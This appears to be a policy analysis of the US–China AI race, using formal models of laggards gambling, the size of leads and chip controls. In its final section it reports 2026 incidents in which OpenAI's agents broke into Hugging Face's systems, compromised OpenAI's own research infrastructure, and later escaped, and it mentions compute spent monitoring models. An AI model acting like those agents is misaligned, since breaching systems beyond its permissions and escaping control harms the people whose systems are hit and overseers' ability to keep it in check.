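Suppose a laggard will end up with 40% of the two sides' combined AI capability if it is careful. It could instead gamble, with a 30% chance of raising its share to 60% and a 70% chance of cutting it to 20%, for an average of 32%. If the benefits of AI are proportional to capability, it should refuse the gamble. But if the side with more than half the capability gets all the benefits, the laggard gets nothing by being careful and an average of 30% of the benefits by gambling. Its payoff is convex in this case because it would gain all the benefits by rising to 60% but has none to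 lose by falling to 20%.

A race can also be partly decisive, as in a model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. In this example, some of the benefits go to the winner alone, and the two sides share the rest in proportion to capability. The laggard should gamble if the part reserved for the winner is more than about 21% of the total.

These figures leave out the risk of disaster, which threatens what the laggard already has. Suppose its existing economy and security are worth 100, winning would add 25, and a shared disaster would destroy everything. If the winner takes only the extra 25, the laggard keeps 100 instead of having 125, so losing deprives it of 20% of what it would have had by winning. The gamble discussed earlier, with a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster, made sense only if that share was above 33%, so here the laggard should not take it. If the winner could also take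 75 of what the laggard already had, the share would rise to 80% and the gamble would make sense.

A winner-take-all market may therefore not be enough to justify a dangerous gamble. A decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, is much more likely to be enough. With these numbers, the laggard's leaders should take the gamble if they think the winner has more than about a 22% chance of gaining such an advantage. Their choice depends on what they believe, even if they are wrong.

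### Three racing companies

Gan's model of three AI companies gives some idea of how much the prize can matter, even when nobody is behind. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on research into more capable AI. A larger share brings it to AI that surpasses top human experts sooner, but doubling the share cuts the time by less than half, because the company's compute keeps growing in the meantime. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize worth as much as the three businesses combined.

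Gan assumes that arriving first improves a company's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. In the main scenario, a company that arrives a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely to win as that rival. A company that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together would win 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrived together. Gan also varies how much an early arrival helps.

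| Effect of arriving early on the odds of winning | Compute spent on research | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Half as strong as in the main scenario | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Main scenario | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Twice as strong | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Even without a contest for the prize, the companies go faster than they would under a common rule, because each counts only a third of the risk its own speed adds. The common rule would reduce the risk to about 6%, or about 4% if every company also spent a quarter of its compute on safety.

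Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company first has to count all the risk it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The 65% share given earlier for the contest is the average of 91% and 39%. The order matters because the effects of the contest and of ignoring risk multiply. A company that ignores two-thirds of the risk treats any reward for speed as if it were three times as large.

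These are illustrative calibrations of companies, not estimates for states. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would spend half their compute on research. The contest therefore accounts for a large share of the gap partly because the model assumes a fast race. If the risk at full speed is 25%, 69% of the gap closes when the contest is removed first, instead of 91%. The companies also start out even and cannot change course if they fall behind, so the model shows how a prize encourages speed rather than how a company that is behind gambles.

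### The case for a decisive advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang on two ways a state might gain such an advantage. The state's AI might improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up, or the state might use AI in a cyberattack that crippled a rival's military command.

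If AI speeds up AI research, a short lead in time can become a large lead in capability. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the same amount of compute produces research ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning, so the second half of the progress takes about three months. A rival following the same path six months later would be less than a third of the way along when the leader finished. The rival would eventually catch up unless the leader used those six months to stop it.

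The leader might do so by making the rival's nuclear weapons useless. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. A state that lost its nuclear deterrent might have to accept whatever the winner demanded.

### The case against

So far, leads in AI have been short. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model only four months after OpenAI released o1, the first model of that kind. OpenAI had kept its methods secret, but o1's release showed competitors that the approach worked. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that the American lead has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, gives a more cautious estimate of "several months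 or more".

Leads in AI are short today, but even a few months' lead could become decisive if AI began to improve itself rapidly. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this self-improvement would keep accelerating. They expect diminishing returns, and think hardware, industrial capacity and electricity would eventually limit progress. China may have an advantage in electricity, since it added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan. But Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. These depend on factories and practical experience, which are harder to copy than software. If the winner depends on compute, the American lead might last longer than the history of AI models suggests.

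A state also has to put a better model to use. Graylin notes that the American military can take more than a year to certify a model for secret work, and believes that Chinese agencies face fewer delays. If the United States were three months ahead but took twelve months to certify a system, while China took six, China would have an equivalent system in service first. If both took twelve months, the American lead would survive, so slow adoption helps the laggard only if the leader adopts more slowly.

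Nuclear deterrence is probably the strongest reason to doubt that the state that comes second would be subjugated. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligent AI. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, which makes them hard to disable by cyberattack. The leading state would have to be confident of destroying or intercepting almost every weapon, because a few survivors could kill millions of people. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quicker to use its weapons in a crisis.

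The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. The Lowy Institute article argues that who built the bomb first mattered greatly during the Second World War, but that coming second, third or fourth may have mattered much less in the Cold War. The United States had a monopoly for four years and did not use it to conquer the Soviet Union. The value of being first depends partly on whether the winner is willing to attack.

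There may also be several races with different winners. Chinese companies concentrate on making models cheaper to run, getting them widely used, and putting AI into robots and other machines. Graylin says China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. A company with the best model may not keep its customers for long, because many of them can switch to a cheaper model that is nearly as good. A country could therefore have the second-best models and still gain a great deal from AI.

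A lead would let one state dominate the other only if its AI improved fast enough, it could turn that AI into military power in time, it could overcome nuclear deterrence, and it was willing to use or threaten force. If each condition had a 50% chance of being met, independently of the others, the combined probability would be about 6%, well below the 22% at which the laggard in the earlier example should gamble. But the conditions are not independent, because AI that improved itself very quickly would be more likely to solve the military problems. Nobody can estimate these probabilities reliably, which leaves a lot of room for governments to disagree.

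### What Americans have said

Many American officials describe AI as a race with one winner, but they disagree about what the winner would gain. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, important members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. This view was part of the reasoning behind the chip export controls.

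The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", describes a contest for "global dominance". It predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, but a country could do that without controlling all the others. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said that winning meant getting the world to use American technology instead of China's. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The administration has also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be a strange decision if it believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world.

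Other statements come closer to the winner-take-all view. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and rejected any "globalist regulation" of it, although he also said that its "bad elements" needed careful management (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals don't fully match human ones. A state that was behind and agreed with him would have even more reason to hurry, but Hegseth was speaking for the side that is ahead, so his statement is not an example of gambling for resurrection.

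AI executives have often made the same case. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. He has proposed that a group of allied countries advance quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

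Some executives may believe the AI race is winner-take-all, but the claim also helps them argue for government contracts and lighter regulation. Transformer reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Such claims are poor evidence of what China is doing, but officials in Beijing can hear them and draw conclusions about American intentions.

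### What Chinese leaders and companies have said

Chinese leaders usually describe AI as a technology for the whole economy. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his July speech to the World AI Conference, Xi (2026) compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries that did not invent electricity still benefited from it, so the comparison suggests that second place would be worth having. Xi wanted AI to be like a fine horse that runs fast and steadily, and he praised China's "AI Plus" programme for spreading it through industry. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence in the speech.

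Chinese policy documents also place little emphasis on AGI. The State Council announced in 2017 that China would become a world leader in AI by 2030, but the AI Plus programme does not mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 commits the government only to "explore development paths" for AGI. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI, but wanted to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services. The armed forces and security agencies also want to use AI.

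Some company heads are more ambitious. Leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less money to spend on it than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alibaba's lower spending is weak evidence of what its leaders believe, because a company short of money and chips would spend less even if its leaders thought the race was winner-take-all.

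### Two readings of Beijing

On one reading, Beijing wants AI mainly to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and can tolerate trailing somewhat in the most capable models. Its actions support this better than its speeches do. Transformer finds no concerted government effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state programme to build AGI would need. After Washington allowed sales of H200 chips to China, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying them. Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that Nvidia had not sold any there by the spring of 2026. A government that expected the race to end soon would probably have let its companies buy the chips.

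But Beijing seems determined not to depend on American technology. Chan compares its effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project, and the five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" in this area. Self-reliance would make sense for a government preparing for decades of competition, but also for one that fears a decisive defeat and does not trust its rival to keep supplying it.

On the other reading, Chinese leaders may come to share the winner-take-all view, perhaps because American leaders keep repeating it. Arbel and Tokson explain how this could happen through a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself look threatening to the other. If American leaders say they are racing for dominance and restrict chips to win, Chinese leaders may conclude that second place is more dangerous than they had thought. Chinese officials who favour caution would then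 find it harder to persuade their colleagues. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, one Chinese participant said the opening line of the American Action Plan had already made it difficult to argue for safety measures at home.

There is little public evidence that China's leaders have changed their minds. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Trump and Xi also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), Beijing said it "respects" the change, and its foreign ministry "attaches importance" to Trump's use of the term. These statements may only have been polite.

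Xi still calls for cooperation. In July he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026), and warned against creating a "new historical injustice". In November he told Trump the technology must stay under human control. These statements don't show whether Beijing thinks the race is winner-take-all, because a laggard that feared a decisive defeat would also have good reason to ask the leader to share its technology and slow down. Beijing would reveal more if it started to pool the country's compute, stopped its companies from publishing their best models, or bought every foreign chip it could get.

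## How the size of the gap changes the laggard's risk-taking

The argument's third premise is that a riskier course would raise the laggard's chance of winning. Even a government that feared second place would have no reason to gamble if the gamble could not succeed. Whether a gamble would help depends partly on how far behind the laggard is. In the earlier contest example, it helped most at a moderate deficit, but that example left out the leader's response and the possibility that a failed gamble would harm both sides. Four models of races for dangerous technology include one or both of these factors, and their results differ on whether a wide gap is safer than a narrow one.

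### Deploying now or waiting

Stafford and colleagues model two states that each want to be first to use a new technology successfully, for example in a swarm of autonomous drones or a cyberattack. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and both can see who is ahead. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without danger. The race proceeds in rounds:

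1. Each state decides whether to wait or deploy. If it deploys, it chooses how powerful a version to use, up to its own level of knowledge.
2. The state with the more powerful version goes first. If the versions are equally powerful, chance decides.
3. The deployment wins the race, causes a shared disaster, or achieves nothing. If it achieves nothing, the other state's deployment takes effect.
4. If the race is not over, each state has the same chance of rising one level before the next round.

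A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build causes a disaster with probability δ₀. If it deploys a version one level below that, the probability falls to δ₁. A state at level 2 can therefore deploy a level-1 version more safely than a state at level 1 can. As before, winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. Let h be the chance that the weaker version ends the race when a state deploys it, whether by winning or by causing a disaster. With the risk of disaster held fixed, a higher h means a better chance of winning. Proposition 2 of the paper compares this gap with a tie at level 2:

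- If e × h is at most 2δ₁, neither state takes any risk, whether or not there is a gap.
- If e × h is above 2δ₁ but no higher than a second threshold, τ, a tie is riskier than a gap.
- If e × h is above τ, a gap is riskier than a tie.

The first threshold comes from the choice facing tied states. If both wait until one masters the technology, each has an even chance of winning and expects to lose e/2. A state that deploys the safer version has a probability h of ending the race and avoiding that expected loss, but adds a risk δ₁ of disaster. It gains if h × e/2 exceeds δ₁.

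The second threshold is roughly the point at which the laggard starts to gamble. Under the earlier gambling condition, a laggard that would otherwise certainly lose should deploy if e × h exceeds δ₀. In the full model, the laggard is more willing to wait because it might catch up, but less willing because the leader might cause a disaster.

In one of their examples, δ₀ is 11%, δ₁ is 1%, and each state has a 1% chance of rising a level in each round. Suppose also that h is 14%. With the weaker version, the laggard then has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys, while a state at level 2 has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The first threshold is 0.02 and the second is about 0.11.

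| Cost of losing (e) | e × h | Chance that a tied race ends in disaster | Chance if the laggard is one level behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.021 | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.070 | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.126 | 6.8% | 41% |

In the second row, both states wait while there is a gap, so the danger comes only from the laggard catching up. In the third row, the leader deploys the safer version and the laggard still waits. In the last row, the laggard deploys in every round until the race ends or it catches up. This raises its chance of winning from about 3% to 11% and the chance of disaster from 7% to 41%. The laggard's expected loss falls only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.84, and the leader is much worse off.

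If the laggard's version had only a 1% chance of winning, the laggard would abstain unless its harm from losing was above about 0.9. In this model, a laggard is therefore dangerous when it is behind and afraid of losing, but still capable enough to win with what it has. One that is too weak gives up, and one that has caught up can get the same performance with less risk.

### What the result depends on

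The most important assumption is that a laggard can win while behind. If the leader waits or its deployment fails, the laggard's weaker version has the same chance of success however far ahead the leader is. This may be reasonable for a cyberattack that works as long as the target is unprepared, but it is less so for a race to superintelligence, where a weaker system might give its owner no lasting advantage.

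Stafford and colleagues prove Proposition 2 only for a low δ₁, an intermediate δ₀, and progress that is either slow enough or fast enough. Their numerical calculations suggest the result holds more widely. Where the states could settle into more than one stable pattern of behaviour, they use the least dangerous one for the comparison, so a real race could be more dangerous at any gap than the model implies.

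The pattern also holds when the model is changed so that a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and it largely holds when even the highest level of knowledge is not safe. When three states compete, having two leaders and one laggard can be safer than having a three-way tie or a single leader, if the harm from losing and the performance of the weaker technology are both moderate.

The model's levels have no fixed size, so we cannot use it to work out how many months behind a "capable" laggard would be. Both states also learn at the same rate in the model, whereas chip export controls are meant to slow one of them.

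### A leader under pressure

In an older model, widening the gap never increases the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each team a capability, c, and lets it choose a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to both.

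Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

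If e is 0.8, for example, the risk of disaster is 100% when the teams are tied, 75% when the gap is 0.2, 50% when it is 0.4, and zero when it is 0.8. For a less hostile pair with an e of 0.4, the risk falls to zero at a gap of 0.4.

The laggard never wins in this model, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the danger comes from a leader that cuts back on safety to stay ahead. Stafford and colleagues reach a different result when losing would be very harmful, because their laggard can use its own dangerous technology.

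### Knowing how far behind one is

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this kind of race. A state with a lower score can still win, and its chance depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the odds. If m measures decisiveness, a state whose score is higher by k wins with probability

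1/(1 + e^(−mk)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, rather than the cost of losing. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5, and 88% if m is 10. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a state gains more by cutting safety.

When the two states can see each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut safety sharply if they are close. When capabilities are secret, a weak state may cut safety in the hope that its rival is weak too, while a strong one can be more careful. In the main example, open information is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

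The race to build intercontinental missiles shows that a state's belief that it is behind can matter more than its actual position. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

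Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the many states that knew how far they were behind the nuclear powers, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and did not try to catch up. But these states also faced retaliation if they built a bomb, and the treaty offered them help with civilian nuclear technology. The cases show that the model can describe past races, but they are too few and too different to test it.

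In the main version of the model, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. When the loser's technology can too, both sides invest less in safety, because each controls only part of the overall risk and its own caution protects it less. This second version is closer to an AI race in which both countries deploy their own systems.

### A leader that waits

A wide gap can also give the leader room to slow down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to improve their technology while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. A disaster can happen whenever the more advanced firm's technology is beyond what safety research can handle.

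In the pacing profile, the follower races until it catches up. The leader sometimes races a little further, then stops and waits for either its rival or safety research to reach it. Once the firms are level and safety research has caught up, both firms advance at the speed of safety research.

Suppose that racing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 2 a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. Each firm's profits then grow at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both slow to the pace of safety research. Because racing together gains them 0.5 a year, they prefer to slow down together only if racing carries a disaster hazard rate of at least 0.5 a year, or about a 39% chance of disaster within a year.

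A firm that slows down alone gives up more. If its rival always races, its profits stop growing, so slowing costs it 1 a year. It will slow down only if the risk from racing is above about 63% a year.

In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the fraction of full speed at which safety advances. Below the first cutoff, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. Above the second, pacing is an equilibrium but constant racing is not. Between them, both are equilibria, so the firms could race even though each would prefer that both pace.

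Even when pacing is an equilibrium, a leader that is already far beyond the safe level keeps racing, because it would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Secrecy can also prevent pacing. With the figures above, a discount rate of 3 a year and a constant disaster risk of 0.9 a year, pacing lasts only if each firm can discover its rival's hidden progress within about seven months. If detection took longer, a firm could build a worthwhile lead before its rival reacted.

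Fudenberg and Koh designed the model for firms but think it might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, the follower earns profits throughout and adds nothing to the risk while it is behind. These features make it more plausible that the leader would wait than it would be in a winner-take-all race. A leader would have less reason to wait if its rival might win outright or cause a disaster with a less advanced system.

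| Model | Can the laggard win from behind? | Whose technology can cause a disaster? | Effect of a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | The winner's | Safer, until there is no risk |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Yes, with luck | The winner's, or both in one version | Usually safer if both sides can see it |
| Stafford and colleagues | Yes, by deploying early | Either side's | More dangerous if the laggard is capable and greatly fears losing |
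| Fudenberg and Koh | There is no final victory | The more advanced firm's | The leader may wait if the risk is high enough |

### What chip export controls change

American policy no longer aims to keep China as far behind as possible on every chip. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export chips in roughly the class of Nvidia's H200 to China, and began reviewing applications case by case. Exporters have to show that American buyers will not go short, have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States, and limit shipments to China to at most half of what they ship to American customers. The change left Nvidia's more powerful B200 under the presumption of refusal and did not relax the limits on chipmaking machines.

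The rule permits a smaller gap but does not guarantee one, since Chinese companies also need Beijing's approval to buy H200s. However, the gap is narrower than one would expect from the export rules alone, because these companies have access to foreign chips through partners abroad.

The controls could affect a gamble in three ways. They make it harder for China to win by careful progress, they may make a gamble less likely to succeed, and they may make second place look more dangerous. These effects pull in different directions. Suppose a laggard's cost of losing is 0.4 and its gamble has a 10% chance of causing a disaster:

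| | Chance of winning carefully | Chance of winning by gambling | Cost of losing above which it gambles | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 10% | 20% | 0.50 | Careful |
| Controls block careful progress only | 0 | 20% | 0.33 | Gamble |
| Controls block both routes | 0 | 2% | 0.83 | Careful |

The second row is a real possibility, because a state that lacks the chips to train a better model may still have enough to rush an existing one into military use. The third row is safe only if the laggard's fear of defeat is limited. If the controls also convinced its leaders that defeat would be almost as bad as a disaster, raising the loss from defeat to 0.9, they would take even the gamble with a 2% chance of success.

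### Whether to widen or narrow the gap

One argument for a wide lead is that it gives the leader time to make its systems safe. A country two years ahead could spend a year on testing and still be a year ahead, whereas a country three months ahead would have to stop testing after three months or let its rival pass. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this directly, because the leader in it is safer when the gap is larger.

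The argument assumes that the laggard either has little chance of winning or does not greatly fear losing, and that the leader will spend its lead on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader does so only when racing is dangerous enough and the leader has not already gone too far beyond the safe level. A government that thought the danger was small might use the extra time to move further ahead.

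The opposing argument is that a wide gap provokes the laggard. This depends on the laggard still being able to win and considering defeat very bad, which is the case in the last row of the table for Stafford and colleagues' model. Helping the laggard catch up would then reduce the risk, because it could compete using technology it understood better. But if the laggard had already given up, the same help might do harm by making a gamble worth trying.

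H200 sales could therefore either reduce or increase China's temptation to gamble. They would reduce it if they made careful progress look worthwhile to a frustrated China, but increase it if they only slightly improved the odds of a gamble that had looked hopeless. Tighter controls might eventually push China too far behind to compete, but before that its leaders could see their chances shrinking and decide to act while they still had some, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

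Stafford and colleagues accept that outside countries might make a race safer by helping either side, but they warn against treating this as a general rule. They think it may work better to build trust between the rivals, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both from deploying an especially dangerous technology. In their model, making defeat less harmful to the loser never increases the risk of disaster, whatever the size of the gap. The gap may still matter for a negotiated solution. In the model of technology-sharing pacts in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), it affects whether the rivals can avoid a race when the rewards of being ahead are high.

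If the American lead is only a few months, China is probably too capable to give up on AI altogether. Whether it could win from behind may depend on how it uses AI. A slightly weaker model might be good enough for a surprise cyberattack, which would put China among the capable laggards. But it might be useless in a race to superintelligence that only the most advanced system could win. Chip controls could therefore discourage one kind of gamble while leaving China with the means and a stronger motive to try another.

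## Whether cutting safety work speeds up a laggard short of compute

Taking risks helps a laggard only if it brings more speed or capability. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it always does, because each unit of safety a team gives up adds a unit to its score. Real safety work slows developers in several ways, some of which matter more when chips are short. If a laggard moved all the chips it uses for safety to other research, it would probably save only a few weeks. Skipping tests and pauses could save more time, but much of that gain would come from using a system sooner rather than building a better one.

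### What safety work costs

Safety work uses compute, researchers and time, and it can require a developer to withhold some of what its models can do.

Developers use compute to test, study, and monitor their models. OpenAI monitors its more capable models when they use tools during reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for this monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute that these models use to run, which is only part of OpenAI's total.

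Tests for dangerous capabilities seem to cost much less. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that a large developer could run the tests in recent American safety bills for about $25 million, while training GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI companies suggested that the bills would add about 1% to training costs, mostly through complexity, extra staff and delay. These are informal guesses, and they leave out the safety work companies do voluntarily. But saving 1% would do little for a laggard with a tenth of its rival's compute.

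Few people work on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that they might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. If chips limit how many experiments a laboratory can run, safety researchers who moved to other projects would compete with their new colleagues for chips, though they might still find ways to train models with less compute. A laggard may also need people more than the leader does, because the leader can use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, for much of its research, and those agents also run on chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of the company's research staff.

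Testing a finished model can delay its release even if the testing takes few chips or people. A developer that withholds capabilities loses customers and influence but can still use the full model itself. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that only a small group of testers would at first get the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities of Astra, its newest and most capable model.

Chip export controls make compute scarcer but don't directly affect the other costs. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) also quotes him as saying that meeting daily demand already took up the vast majority of Chinese developers' compute. A laggard in this position could free far more chips by serving fewer customers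 than by cutting safety work. Restricting its releases might therefore speed up its research, but the lost revenue would leave less money for new chips.

We lack comparable figures for how much Chinese developers spend on safety or how long they test their models. Epoch AI, a research organization, took research compute figures for two developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the companies' Hong Kong share listing documents. But those figures cover research as a whole and don't show how much went to safety.

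### Moving compute from safety to research

Gan's model of racing companies includes a formula for how long research takes. In the main scenario, a developer gives 50% of its compute to research into more capable AI, 5% to safety and 45% to serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months and, as before, it takes 18 months to reach AI that surpasses top human experts. At any given level of capability, quadrupling the compute for research doubles the speed of that research.

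If x is the share of compute that goes to research and T is the time in months, these figures give

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

The last bracket equals 1.83. If the developer moves its whole safety share to research, x rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and the square root falls from 1 to 0.953. The right-hand side is then 2.74, so T is about 17.5 months, which saves the developer about 16 days.

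Gan assumes that all companies have the same compute, so the paper gives no figures for a laggard. We can extend the formula to a developer with a fraction k of the leader's compute by replacing x with k × x. If k is a quarter, the square root is 2 and the right-hand side is 1 + 2 × 1.83, or 4.66, which gives 26.6 months. The laggard rows in the table come from our extension.

| | √(0.5/kx) | 2^(T/12) | Months needed |
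|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, with safety work | 1 | 2.83 | 18.0 |
| Leader, without it | 0.953 | 2.74 | 17.5 |
| Laggard with a quarter of the compute, with safety work | 2 | 4.66 | 26.6 |
| The same laggard, without it | 1.907 | 4.49 | 26.0 |
| Laggard with a tenth of the compute, with safety work | 3.162 | 6.78 | 33.1 |
| The same laggard, without it | 3.015 | 6.51 | 32.4 |

Cutting safety work saves little time because moving the safety share of compute to research adds only 10% to research compute. In the model, every developer's compute grows by 10% in about 25 days anyway, so the cut cannot save more than about 25 days, however few chips the laggard has. A laggard with a quarter of the leader's compute would save about 4.5 months if it doubled its chips instead.

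The laggard would save more time under other assumptions. If safety used 20% of its compute instead of 5%, moving it all to research would save about 2.2 months. If chip controls slowed the growth of its compute to a doubling every 12 months instead of every six, cutting safety would save 1.1 of the 36 months it would need. And if customers used 80% of its compute, leaving 15% for research and 5% for safety, moving the safety share to research would cut the time from 35.3 months to 33.1, but taking the same 5% from customers would save just as much. In all these cases, the laggard would still finish long after the leader.

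Cutting safety work also makes developers in the model much less safe. Gan assumes that half of their safety learning needs no dedicated compute, so a developer that used none would learn about safety half as fast. The model's equations then imply that a developer with the leader's compute would finish 16 days earlier but raise its chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 94%, though neither percentage is a forecast.

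A laggard could gamble on its research methods instead of on safety, but a shortage of chips makes this harder too. Experiments that are unlikely to work use chips that it needs to serve customers or make more reliable improvements. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at the same conference as Lin that Chinese developers were experts at getting the most out of a few chips but lacked "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm".

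The formula includes only one input to safety work, which is compute. It omits researchers and time spent on tests, as well as accidents that interrupt research. It also assumes that the laggard does all the research itself, whereas a real one could copy some of the leader's methods.

### Skipping tests and pauses

The time that safety tests take may matter much more than the compute they use. Suppose a laggard finishes its model three months after the leader, and both normally test for six months before release. By skipping its tests, the laggard could release three months before the leader. But if both normally test for a week, skipping the tests would still leave the laggard almost three months behind.

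Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. A rival whose tests are equally short has little time left to save. Developers can also work on their next model while they test the last one, so long tests delay the use of a model more than they delay research.

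OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much pauses in training delay research. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 20 July OpenAI found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Several delays followed over the next four months.

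| What OpenAI delayed | Length of the delay |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August, more than five weeks after the shutdown |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, after a September escape | 11 days |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Cancelled, with GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |

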